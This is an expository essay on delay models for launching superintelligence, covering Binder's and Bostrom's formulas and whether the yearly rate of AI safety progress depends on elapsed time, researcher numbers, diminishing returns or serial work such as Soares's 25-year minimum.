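# Calendar time versus research effort: what sets the yearly rate of AI safety progress

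## Why delay models need a yearly rate of safety progress

AI safety research studies how to build and run AI systems so that they do not cause serious harm, and above all so that systems more capable than people still do what people intend. Much of the case for slowing AI development depends on this research making advanced AI safer with each year of delay. Delay also has drawbacks, because wars and pandemics remain possible in the meantime and people keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might help cure.

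A delay model is a mathematical model used to find the best date to go ahead, given the benefits and drawbacks of waiting. Its result depends heavily on the fraction by which each year of waiting lowers the danger. Modellers usually treat this fraction as constant. Whether they are right to do so depends on whether safety research advances with the passing of time, the amount of work people put in, or access to capable AI.

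### The choice between going ahead and waiting

Suppose a society could launch a superintelligent system, one that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, on any date it chose. A launch on date t ends in catastrophe with probability R(t), a one-off danger called the transition risk. Each year the society waits, it faces a probability m that something else destroys it first. This is the background hazard, and the cumulative risk from it grows with the length of the wait.

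The yearly risk-reduction rate, r, connects the two. It is the proportional fall in transition risk per year of waiting. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, a transition risk of 50 percent becomes 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares choosing when to launch superintelligence to the choice of a heart patient who can have a dangerous operation now or wait for a better surgeon. Each day of waiting carries a small chance of a fatal heart attack. Whether to wait depends on how fast surgeons are improving, and a patient with no idea of that rate has no good way to choose a date. Bostrom concedes that the comparison is simplified, since advanced AI may arrive gradually with no single launch day, but he expects the same trade-off to apply in that case.

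### Binder's rule

Damon Binder worked out a very simple version of this model in 2021. His planner aims only to maximise the probability that humanity ends up with a safe superintelligence. A successful launch permanently removes the background hazard, and a failed one causes extinction. Binder leaves out fates worse than extinction and treats all good outcomes as equally good.

Humanity first has to survive the wait. With a constant hazard m, the survival probability S shrinks according to dS/dt = −mS, so S = e^(−mt). Then the launch has to go well, which happens with probability 1 − R(t). The overall chance of success from a launch at date t is the product:

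P(t) = e^(−mt) (1 − R(t))

To find the best date, differentiate:

P′(t) = e^(−mt) [ −R′(t) − m(1 − R(t)) ]

Inside the bracket, −R′(t) is the safety that a little more waiting buys, and m(1 − R(t)) is the chance of success that it throws away. Waiting pays while the gain exceeds the loss. Now let transition risk fall at a constant proportional rate from its starting value R₀, so that R(t) = R₀e^(−rt) and −R′(t) = rR(t). Gain and loss are equal when

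rR / (1 − R) = m

and solving for R gives the risk at which to launch:

R* = m / (m + r)

The left-hand side of the balance shrinks steadily as R falls, so the two sides are equal at only one level of risk, R*, which is a maximum. If today's risk, R₀, is already at or below R*, the best date is today. Otherwise the best wait is the time risk takes to fall to R*, which is t* = (1/r) ln(R₀/R*).

In Binder's example, transition risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The rule gives 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1 percent, as the largest risk worth accepting. At a transition risk of 1 percent, another year of work removes a tenth of that risk, which raises the overall chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and another year of exposure to the background hazard lowers it by almost exactly the same amount. At a transition risk of 50 percent, the work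 raises the chance of success by 5 points and the exposure lowers it by 0.05, so stopping there would be a serious mistake. Starting from 50 percent, the best wait is about 38 years, which raises the overall chance of success to about 95 percent.

Delay models need r, the yearly rate of safety progress, to give a usable launch date. Without it, they give only an upper limit on the wait. The chance of success after waiting t years can never exceed e^(−mt), the chance of surviving the wait, so a wait is certainly too long once e^(−mt) drops below 1 − R₀, the chance of success from launching today. With a starting risk of 50 percent and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, that happens after 693 years. Someone who knows the hazard and the starting risk exactly, but nothing about the rate of safety progress, can therefore conclude only that the launch should come at some point in the next seven centuries.

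The hazard also depends on whose survival is at stake. Binder notes that a government afraid of nuclear attack faces a larger hazard than humanity does, and will launch sooner. If it estimates its own hazard at 1 percent a year, with the same 10 percent rate of progress, it accepts a transition risk of about 9 percent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12 percent to 5 percent could then do harm, because the government would launch at 5 percent when humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 percent.

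### The same rate with human mortality as the hazard

Bostrom goes much further in this direction. He asks what would give people now alive the most expected years of life, and for them the main danger of waiting is ordinary death. He assumes an average remaining life of 40 years without superintelligence, which makes the hazard 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

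Safety progress enters exactly as it does in Binder's model, as a single constant rate. (Bostrom quotes the percentage by which risk falls in a year and converts it with r = −ln(1 − that fraction), so a 10 percent yearly fall means r = 0.105.) Writing m₀ for the hazard before launch and m₁ for the hazard after it, the risk at which to launch is

R* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This is Binder's formula with a small correction for occasional deaths after a successful launch. But the results differ greatly because the hazard is 25 times as large. The table applies both formulas to a launch that carries a 50 percent risk today.

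| Yearly fall in transition risk | Hazard 0.1% a year: risk accepted | Hazard 0.1% a year: best wait | Hazard 2.5% a year: risk accepted | Hazard 2.5% a year: best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 3 months | 93% | none |
| 1% | 9% | 170 years | 69% | none |
| 10% | 0.9% | 38 years | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 0.14% | 8.4 years | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 0.04% | 3.1 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

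In both cases the wait first lengthens and then shortens as progress gets faster. Bostrom remarks on this pattern, and the arithmetic of a single year explains it. With his hazard and a rate of progress of 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by half a percentage point. Over that year 2.5 percent of people die, each of whom had an even chance of a very long life. That is a loss of about 1.25 points, so waiting is a net loss from the first day. At 10 percent a year, the first year cuts the risk by 5 points for the same loss, so it is worth waiting. At 90 percent the first year is worth even more, but after 1.7 years the risk is down to about 1 percent, and a further year could remove less than one point while losing about 2.5.

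An early launch can follow from pessimism about safety research or from great confidence in it. With a 50 percent starting risk and Bostrom's hazard, the formula gives no wait if safety work removes less than about 2.3 percent of the risk each year. The wait is longest, at 9.6 years, when the rate is around 8 percent, and it shortens again at higher rates. Hardly anyone could defend a rate of 2 percent over 8 percent, or the reverse, but with the other inputs fixed, that choice determines whether to launch today or wait most of a decade.

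The exact waits also deserve some caution because a reader who had recoded the model reported an error in the published table of delays, in a comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. For a 95 percent starting risk and 1 percent yearly progress, the table lists 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. In any case, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

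Other inputs matter besides the rate. With a 50 percent starting risk and 1 percent yearly progress, Bostrom's basic model favors launching immediately. When he discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year, it favors waiting 29 years, because centuries of extra life then count for much less. Several readers raised a more fundamental objection, that the model leaves out future generations. The reader who found the error also calculated what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Bostrom replied that he considers the narrow view a component worth working out, not the correct view. These disagreements are about what to value, so they would remain even if everybody knew r. But every side needs r, since someone who cares about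 distant generations also has to know how much a year of delay reduces the risk.

If the model gives a wait of three years today, it will give two years when rerun next year, so the launch date stays the same, provided the transition risk has fallen at the assumed rate. The reader who recoded the model also suspected that it could never reach a launch, because it should give three years again if people's life expectancy is the same next year. But the formula sets the level of risk at which to launch, and a year of safety progress brings the risk closer to that level. If little safety work gets done that year, the launch date has to move later.

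### What a constant rate leaves out

In both models, transition risk depends only on the date. The expression R₀e^(−rt) has no term for the number of safety researchers, their budget or their tools. A year of work by 100 researchers therefore cuts the remaining risk by the same fraction as a year of work by 10,000 researchers with AI systems that write their code and run their experiments. That could be true if safety research mostly needs time, but it is a substantive claim about how research works, and the models contain no argument for it.

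Repainting a house shows the difference between the possible units. The first coat has to dry overnight before the second goes on, however many painters there are, so drying is measured in elapsed time. Scraping off the old paint is measured in painter-days, because four painters will finish it much sooner than one. Equipment also matters, since a painter with a spray gun covers in an hour a wall that would take most of a day with a brush. How much of the house gets painted per day therefore depends on the number of painters, their equipment and how much of the remaining work is drying.

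The corresponding units for safety research are the calendar year, the researcher-year (one person working full time on safety for one year) and the researcher-year adjusted for AI assistance. A delay is measured in calendar time. The number of researcher-years it adds depends on how many people work during it, and the adjusted number also depends on their AI tools. A ten-year delay with 100 researchers and a one-year delay with 1,000 both add 1,000 researcher-years, but if r is constant, the ten-year delay changes the logarithm of the risk ten times as much.

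A constant r might still be a fair approximation if the remaining problems get harder about as fast as the field grows, so that each year's larger effort removes the same share of the remaining risk. Some such explanation is probably necessary, because a constant r implies that cutting the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent takes as long as cutting it from 50 percent to 25 percent, which is far from obvious. But r would then be constant only because two trends happen to cancel, and it would stop being constant when either trend changed.

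The basic models assume a constant rate of safety progress mostly because it makes the mathematics easy, and the modellers know this is a simplification. Bostrom says the rate is likely to vary across stages of development, and later in the same paper he lets it vary. The earlier work he lists includes a 2024 piece by Houlden, which explores versions of a related economic model where safety progress comes from pausing or from investment.

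The yearly rate of safety progress in delay models is an assumption, because nobody has measured safety progress in units of risk. Researchers can count how often a model complies with a harmful request, or how often a test catches a flaw they planted, but they have no accepted way to convert a better score into a change in the probability of catastrophe. The transition to advanced AI is also a one-off event, so there are no past launches from which to estimate a frequency. Bostrom therefore runs his model for yearly risk reductions from zero to 99 percent, under labels from "glacial" to "ultra-fast", and describes some of the values as perhaps unrealistically extreme.

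Tracking changes in experts' yearly risk estimates would not measure the rate of safety progress either. Bostrom points out that his single rate covers two benefits of safety work, making a system less dangerous and revealing how dangerous it already is. An expert who learned that a system had been fairly safe all along would report a lower risk, although nobody had made it any safer. Excellent research could also raise the estimate, by revealing that a system is more dangerous than the expert had thought.

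Every value of r is therefore a judgment. Someone who offers "10 percent a year" also assumes something about the people and tools in that year, usually without saying so. They may be picturing the field at its present size or as they expect it to be in ten years, and the rates in those two cases could be very different.

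## How a rate per researcher-year becomes a rate per year

If one researcher removes a known share of the remaining risk in a year, multiplying that share by the number of researchers gives the yearly risk-reduction rate. But each researcher may contribute less as the field gets crowded or uses up its easier problems, and three simple assumptions about this lead to very different yearly rates.

Let L be the number of people working full time on safety research, so that the field adds L researcher-years every year. Let E be cumulative effort, the total of all researcher-years so far. (AI assistance would enter as a multiplier on L.) In symbols, the yearly rate r is −(dR/dt)/R. Since E grows by L each year, the chain rule splits r into two factors:

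r = [ −(dR/dE) / R ] × L

The bracketed term is the share of the remaining risk that one more researcher-year removes. Its unit is "per researcher-year" and L is in researcher-years per year, so their product is a rate per year. The three assumptions differ only in the bracketed term.

In this example, a field of 600 researchers grows by 21 percent a year, round numbers of the same order as recent counts of people in technical AI safety. The risk is now 50 percent and is falling at r = 9.5 percent a year. The calculation uses continuous rates, so yearly growth of 21 percent becomes g = ln 1.21 = 0.19, and r = 9.5 percent means that risk falls by 9.1 percent of its starting value over a full year. The difference between r and the full-year fall is larger when r is high. For example, r = 64 percent means a fall of 47 percent.

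### A fixed share of the risk per researcher-year

Suppose every researcher-year removes the same fraction k of whatever risk remains. Then the bracket is simply k, and

r = kL

If 600 people produce a yearly rate of 9.5 percent, k is 0.095/600, or about 0.00016. One person working for a year then removes about 0.016 percent of the remaining risk, which is about 0.008 percentage points when the risk is 50 percent. This k is illustrative because both the rate and the headcount are assumed.

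If the field stays at 600 researchers, r stays at 9.5 percent, which gives the constant-rate model that Binder and Bostrom use. If the field keeps growing by 21 percent a year, r grows at the same rate. After five years there are about 1,560 researchers and r is about 25 percent; after ten years there are about 4,040 and r is about 64 percent. By then the risk has fallen from 50 percent to 2.9 percent, compared with 19 percent at a constant rate.

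If k is fixed and the field grows, r grows too, so a delay model with a constant r understates how much safety a later year of waiting would add.

### Crowding

Ten times as many researchers may not get ten times as much done in a year. Some will duplicate each other's work, and some will wait for the same experiment to finish. The crowding exponent λ allows for this:

r = kL^λ

With λ = 1 there is no crowding, and the formula reduces to r = kL. With λ = 0.5, doubling the field multiplies r by √2, a 41 percent increase. (k has to change with λ so that 600 people still give 9.5 percent.) If the field keeps growing, r grows at λg instead of g. It reaches about 15 percent after five years and 25 percent after ten, so crowding at this level roughly doubles the time needed to reach any given rate.

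Because of crowding, the effect of a delay also depends on how its researcher-years are spread over time. With λ = 1, ten years with 100 researchers and one year with 1,000 cut the risk by the same proportion. With λ = 0.5, the logarithm of the risk falls about 3.2 times as far in the ten years as in the one year.

At λ = 0, r equals k however many researchers there are, which is what a constant yearly rate means if taken literally. Hiring more researchers would then not reduce risk.

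### Risk as a power of cumulative effort

Crowding concerns how many people work at the same moment. A separate possibility is that researchers solve the easy problems first, so that each researcher-year achieves less than the ones before it even if the field never grows. A common way to express this is a power law, in which each one percent increase in cumulative effort cuts the risk by β percent:

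R = R₀(E/E₀)^(−β)

Here R₀ and E₀ are today's risk and today's cumulative effort. Taking logarithms gives ln R = ln R₀ − β ln(E/E₀), and differentiating with respect to time gives

r = βL/E

One researcher-year now removes a share β/E of the risk, and that share shrinks as cumulative effort E grows. The stock exponent β is 0.5 in this example, so cumulative effort must quadruple to halve the risk. Like k, this value is illustrative.

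To get a yearly rate from this formula, one also needs E. If the field has always grown at the rate g, its size s years ago was Le^(−gs), and adding up all the past years gives

E = L/g

For 600 researchers this is 600/0.19, or about 3,150 researcher-years. Substituting E = L/g into r = βL/E cancels the headcount:

r = βg

With β = 0.5 and g = 0.19, r is 9.5 percent a year for as long as that growth continues. It stays constant because each year's effort grows as fast as the total, so it is always the same fraction of the total. Fields of 60 and 6,000 people would have the same r if both grew at 21 percent a year, because r depends on the field's growth rate, not its size.

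When growth stops, r starts to fall at once, even if nobody leaves and the researchers are as good as before. If the field stays at 600 researchers, it adds 600 researcher-years each year to a growing total, E. After five years E is about 6,150 and r is 0.5 × 600/6,150, or about 4.9 percent. After ten years E is about 9,150 and r is about 3.3 percent.

| Assumption | Hiring | r now | r after 5 years | r after 10 years | Risk after 10 years |
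|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share per researcher-year | 21% growth | 9.5% | 25% | 64% | 2.9% |
| Crowding, λ = 0.5 | 21% growth | 9.5% | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| Power of cumulative effort, β = 0.5 | 21% growth | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 19% |
| Fixed share, with or without crowding | stops | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 19% |
| Power of cumulative effort, β = 0.5 | stops | 9.5% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 29% |

Two rows of the table have the same constant 9.5 percent for different reasons. In one, the field has stopped growing and each researcher-year is as productive as the last. In the other, the field is growing, but diminishing returns cancel the effect of that growth. A constant r in a delay model could represent either case. If funding for new positions ran out, r would stay the same in the first case but fall in the second.

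They also give different results for a sudden expansion. Suppose the field doubles overnight to 1,200 people and then stops hiring. With a fixed share per researcher-year and no crowding, r doubles to 19 percent and stays there. With the power law, r also jumps to 19 percent but falls to 6.6 percent after five years and 4.0 percent after ten, not far above the 3.3 percent it would have reached by then without the expansion.

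The formula E = L/g assumes steady growth since the field began, which no real field has had. If most of the 600 researchers had arrived recently, cumulative effort might be only 1,500 researcher-years, and r would start at 20 percent. If the number of researchers then grew 21 percent a year, r would fall to about 12 percent after five years and 10 percent after ten. The rate settles at βg, but this takes about a decade, which is longer than many proposed delays.

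### How research produces knowledge

All of these formulas go straight from researchers to risk. Economists who study growth have a more careful account of the first half of that journey, from researchers to knowledge. They call it the idea production function. The version in general use comes from the economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, and Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, sets it out in full. Writing Q for the stock of knowledge (Jones uses A), it is

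dQ/dt = νL^λ Q^φ

New knowledge per year depends on the current number of researchers, L, and on what earlier researchers have found, Q. The constant ν sets the overall speed, and λ is again the crowding exponent. Jones expects λ to be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect present researchers. Earlier results can make new ones easier, as when a researcher starts from a method someone else has already debugged. Jones calls this "standing on shoulders", and it pushes φ above zero. But researchers also tend to find the most obvious ideas first, which pushes φ below zero. Jones compares this to a pond with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. When the two effects cancel, φ is zero and a researcher finds as much new knowledge per year as researchers did in the past.

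Dividing both sides by Q gives the growth rate of knowledge:

(dQ/dt)/Q = νL^λ / Q^(1−φ)

For this to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow at the same rate. The top grows at λg. The bottom grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of knowledge. Setting them equal gives the steady growth rate:

growth rate of knowledge = λg/(1 − φ)

This holds for any φ below 1. If a field grows 19 percent a year and has no crowding, its knowledge grows 19 percent a year when φ = 0, 38 percent when φ = 0.5, and 9.5 percent when φ = −1. Crowding with λ = 0.5 would halve each of these rates.

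Headcount has dropped out, as it did from r = βg. In Jones's full model, moving a larger share of the workforce into research raises the level of knowledge but not its long-run growth rate, which depends on population growth. This makes it hard to extrapolate the safety field's present pace. A field can grow by 21 percent a year only by drawing people from other work, and eventually it would run out of them. If it then grew by 1 percent a year, the power law with β = 0.5 would give a yearly rate of 0.5 percent.

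The models that Jones was correcting set φ to 1. The growth rate of knowledge is then νL^λ, so it rises with the number of researchers, just as r does when each researcher-year removes a fixed share of the risk. Jones argued that this prediction conflicts with the historical record of industrialised economies. That is some reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that r will climb to 64 percent merely because the field grows. The record concerns the growth of whole economies, and r could rise for a different reason in safety research.

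Some growth models also treat safety as a product of research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes two, by Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), in which inventors can work on either conventional technology or safety technology. Under fairly standard assumptions, a society moves more of its effort into safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, while survival matters as much as ever. In such a model the size of the safety field depends on wealth, so g is something to explain and not just an input.

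### From knowledge to risk

The production function has no term for risk. A field can learn a great deal about how AI systems work without making a catastrophe much less likely, so linking research progress to risk requires a further assumption.

Even in the simplest setting, where λ = 1 and φ = 0 so that knowledge is proportional to cumulative effort, the yearly rate r depends heavily on how knowledge reduces risk. If each new unit of knowledge removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, then so does each researcher-year, and r = kL. If instead each 1 percent increase in knowledge removes a fixed percentage of the risk, then r = βL/E. With the same researchers and the same discoveries, r after ten years of growth is 64 percent under the first assumption and 9.5 percent under the second.

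Proofreading illustrates the difference. If every error in a manuscript is equally easy to spot, each reading catches the same share of those left, such as a tenth. If some errors are glaring and others subtle, the first readings catch the glaring ones and later readings catch a smaller and smaller share of what is left. With a suitable mix of easy and hard errors, the number left follows a power law. Dangerous flaws in AI systems probably vary in how hard they are to find, which favours the power law, though people have also fixed whole classes of software errors at once by changing the programming language.

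For values of φ other than zero, suppose that each one percent of extra knowledge cuts the risk by θ percent. With λ = 1, integrating the production function makes knowledge proportional to E^(1/(1−φ)), if the field started from almost nothing. The risk is then a power of cumulative effort with

β = θ/(1 − φ)

A β of 0.5 could therefore come from a field where past discoveries make new ones much easier but knowledge does little to lower the risk (φ = 0.5, θ = 0.25), or from one where discoveries get harder but each lowers the risk a lot (φ = −1, θ = 1). Studies of other sciences might suggest a plausible value for φ, but they cannot supply one for θ.

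The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is easier to estimate for AI software than for safety research, because researchers can measure software efficiency by how much computing power a system needs to reach a given score. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that this efficiency doubles about every six months and compares its growth rate with that of research effort. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a value for λ/(1 − φ). Safety research has no agreed measure comparable to efficiency.

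One way around the missing measure is to define safety knowledge by the protection it gives. The economist Li Gan does this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an AI company during an 18-month run-up to systems that outperform top human experts. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) units of knowledge halves the danger from every later system at a given level of capability and speed of development. Since this link between knowledge and danger is true by definition, the model's real assumption is about how fast such knowledge accumulates.

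In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, knowledge grows by the same amount each month as long as safety research keeps the same share of the company's computing power. That computing power doubles every six months, so a fixed 5 percent share provides eight times as much computing by the end of the 18 months, but learning is no faster. Raising the share speeds up learning only modestly. In the formula in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, since it can come, for example, from what the company notices in systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share. Going from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and going from 5 to 100 percent would multiply its speed by only 2.7.

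At the resulting rate, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger and a year removes 64 percent, far more than 9.5 percent. Gan set the rate so that a 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, rather than estimating it from research output. Both probabilities are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats the productivity of safety research as the central unknown.

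Gan's research reduces the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month, which differs slightly from reducing the probability R. If H is the hazard added up over the whole transition, the probability is 1 − e^(−H). Halving H turns a probability of 75 percent into 50 percent, not 37.5. At low risk, the hazard and the probability fall by nearly the same percentage. But at a risk of 50 percent, a 9.5 percent fall in hazard lowers the probability by only about 6.6 percent, so a modeller who uses hazard will see slower progress at first from the same research.

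The assumption looks weakest in requiring the curve to keep its shape over a wide range, whichever quantity research reduces. Lowering the risk from 2 to 1 percent may take longer than lowering it from 50 to 49 percent, because it removes half of the risk rather than one fiftieth. Some people still expect the risk to fall by about the same number of percentage points every year, because they think a growing field and more relevant experiments will make up for diminishing returns. With the example's starting values, these two steps need the following numbers of researcher-years.

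| Assumption | From 50% to 49% | From 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of percentage points per researcher-year | 126 | 126 |
| Fixed share of remaining risk per researcher-year | 127 | 4,400 |
| Power of cumulative effort, β = 0.5 | 130 | 5.9 million |

The three assumptions differ by only a few researcher-years at the start, which makes them almost impossible to tell apart, but they end up differing by a factor of tens of thousands. The straight line is hard to believe near the bottom, since it implies that 600 people would eliminate all risk in ten and a half years. The power law is also extreme, since the example's field would need 41 years of uninterrupted 21 percent growth to get risk from 50 percent to the 1 percent at which Binder's planner would launch. By then it would have 1.5 million researchers. If each researcher-year removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, the same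 growth gets there in about 11 years, when the field would have 5,300 researchers.

Progress might be uneven. The risk could barely change for years, then fall from 40 percent to 5 percent in a short time because of a single method that reliably made advanced systems do what people intend. The last few percentage points could then be the hardest to remove if they come from failures nobody has thought of, or fairly easy if researchers were by then working directly on the systems they planned to launch.

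Research may also be unable to remove some of the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that extinction risk falls exponentially with spending toward a floor. In the baseline, half of the risk cannot be removed, and Jones varies that share from none to all. The effectiveness of spending is just as uncertain. He assumes that spending a full year of GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and varies that share from zero to 99 percent.

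If the risk has a floor at 25 percent, the yearly rate r for the 600 researchers falls over time even when every researcher-year removes the same share of the removable risk. With no further hiring, r drops from 9.5 percent to 5.3 percent after five years and 2.5 percent after ten. The power law without a floor gave 4.9 and 3.3 percent, so even a decade of perfect measurements might not show which of the two applies. No amount of further hiring would bring the risk below the floor, whereas under the power law the same 600 researchers would bring it below 25 percent after about 16 years and continue to reduce it.

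## The view that progress needs elapsed time

With a crowding exponent of zero, extra researchers add nothing to the yearly rate. This describes some kinds of work quite well, though it sounds absurd for a whole field. Nobody can prove a theorem about a concept that nobody has thought of yet, and hiring a second mathematician does not halve the time the first one needs to think of it. Research steps that must follow one another are called serial work. If serial work is the slowest part of safety research, the finishing date depends on how long those steps take and hardly at all on the size of the field.

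Yudkowsky (2013) made an early version of the argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI is friendly AI, or AI that is safe for humanity). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought humanity would most likely fail because of the "total serial research depth" of the theory it needed. He argued that safe AI takes mathematics and insight, whereas people could cobble together an unsafe system from many separate pieces and a lot of computing power. He therefore preferred slower economic growth, with dangerous AI due in 2055 instead of 2035.

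### The 25-year minimum

Nate Soares, who then ran the same institute, illustrated the idea with a toy model in 2022. It concerns alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces, and adding people doesn't speed up any of them.

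If L people share W researcher-years of work, and the longest unbreakable chunk takes D years, the total time T has two lower limits:

T ≥ max(W/L, D)

The first limit, W/L, is the time the work would take if it divided perfectly. Ten people need 100 years for the 1,000 researcher-years, 20 people need 50, and 40 people need 25. At 40, four people work on the long chunks while the other 36 get through the remaining 900 researcher-years, and everyone finishes together. Beyond that point only D matters. With 184 people, 180 of them finish after five years and then have nothing to do for the next 20. With 10,000 people the answer is still 25 years. (This assumes that the four chunks can run side by side, as Soares's own use of the model implies. If each had to wait for the one before, the minimum would be 100 years.)

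Suppose AGI is 26 years away. A project that brings it forward by two years leaves 24 years for a 25-year job, which is fatal even if the project also completes all 900 of the divisible researcher-years. Soares aimed this argument at colleagues who defended research that makes AI more capable on the grounds that it helps alignment even more. Some of them also expected a surge of talent and money into alignment once dangerous systems were close. Soares doubted that, but argued that such a surge would fail anyway because it would supply many researcher-years in only a few calendar years.

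Hiring helps more in Soares's model than it seems to. He considers it more realistic that the 900 researcher-years would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. That is 18,000 researcher-years of employment, which would require 720 people if spread over 25 years. A field of 600 would need 30 years, so hiring would still shorten the time needed until the field had grown by about a fifth.

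### Why one step might take decades

The whole model depends on the 25-year chunks, and Soares does not claim that all alignment work resembles them. Many people can study how present systems behave, because they can make their observations at the same time. He thinks work that needs a theoretical understanding of minds, or the right concepts for thinking about them, is much harder to divide up.

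Soares compares this second kind of work with Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. Einstein realised in 1907 that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. He took eight years to turn this into a theory of gravity, partly because he did not know the geometry of curved spaces, which he began to learn in 1912 with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. A thousand physicists hired in 1907 could not have divided up the search for the final equations, since nobody yet knew that they should describe curved spacetime. Grothendieck replaced the basic objects of his field with far more general ones, and problems that had looked intractable became approachable. Soares thinks advances like these require somebody to withdraw for several years and rethink the concepts.

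Waiting for a new generation of researchers can take even longer. Soares thinks technical fields often grow up around concepts that are slightly wrong. A field's students then learn enough technique to see the problem clearly while they are still young enough to look for a completely different approach. He cites Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die. If alignment needs three such generational changes, Soares does not expect any field, however large or prestigious, to fit them into five years, and he considers even 25 years optimistic.

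These advances may have taken much longer than they had to. Einstein worked at a patent office until 1909, and few physicists were working on the same problem. Grothendieck, by contrast, wrote up the new foundations with Jean Dieudonné, and his student Pierre Deligne completed the proof of the conjectures that had motivated much of the work. Grothendieck set the direction, but the team got through the mathematics much sooner than he could have alone.

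One reader objected that Soares's examples nearly all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up enormously in wartime. A defender of the argument replied that wartime engineers usually know what they are trying to build. Alignment researchers do not yet have a well-specified problem, but once somebody finds the right framework, many engineers could work on it in parallel. So the disagreement is largely about how much of the framework is missing, and whether researchers could find it by thinking more or would first need more advanced systems to study.

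Support may speed up even a step that only one person can take. Readers of Soares's argument suggested assistants, operations staff, research retreats and AI tools, which could all save time even when adding researchers no longer helps. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues for economic growth on similar grounds. In a more productive economy each person gets more done in a working life, so one researcher can complete a sequence of steps that would otherwise pass through several people, each starting out ignorant. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said that institutions such as peer review already let people share naturally serial work, and credited these institutions with the quick exploration of new areas of mathematics.

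These replies weaken the claim that 25 years is a fixed minimum. If better support saved a fifth of the time on every step, Soares's chunks would take 20 years. But the replies don't weaken his point about headcount, because better support would save time by making the same few people faster.

### Researchers with separate visions

Soares also argues that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack". Each pursues a separate vision of how to solve the problem, so a new researcher adds another attempt and does little to speed up the existing ones. This may be partly because a lead researcher's intuitions are hard to pass on, as one of Soares's readers observed about conceptual work in general.

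In his toy example, a vision takes one person 30 years to work out. Ten people who could divide that work perfectly would finish in three years, but ten people each working on their own vision would still need 30.

The extra attempts are still useful. If each vision has a 10 percent chance of being right, and they succeed or fail independently, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of a solution and twenty give 88 percent. Extra attempts can also bring the first success forward if some visions take less time than others. The last column of the table assumes that every vision works but takes between 20 and 40 years, with all durations equally likely. The average time to the first success among n researchers is then 20 + 20/(n + 1) years.

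| Researchers | Years if they share the work perfectly | Years if each vision takes exactly 30 | Average years to first success if visions take 20 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 30 | 24 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 20.2 |

Going from one researcher to ten saves about eight years, and adding another 90 saves less than two more. If the deadline is 25 years away, a single researcher has a 25 percent chance of finishing in time. With ten researchers, the chance that at least one finishes in time is 94 percent. If the deadline is 19 years away, nobody finishes in time, however many people try.

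This limit exists only because every vision takes at least 20 years. Suppose instead that a solution needs one lucky idea, and that each researcher has the same small chance of having it every year, with an average wait of 30 years. Ten researchers then wait three years on average for the first success, the same as if they had divided the work perfectly. Separate attempts therefore fail to add speed only if researchers spend most of the 30 years on steps that depend on one another. Someone who thinks alignment depends on a flash of insight should want to hire as many independent thinkers as possible.

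Independence matters too, since ten visions built on the same mistaken premise will fail together. The economist Phil Trammell makes a similar point about AI researchers in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Researchers' separateness stops their efforts from adding up, but it could also make the additional attempts worth having.

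### Whether capability research is any less serial

Soares's warning about wasted time also depends on research on making AI more capable being less serial than alignment research. If capability research also required 25 years of serial work, extra parallel work on capabilities would not bring AGI closer, and so would not reduce the time alignment researchers have.

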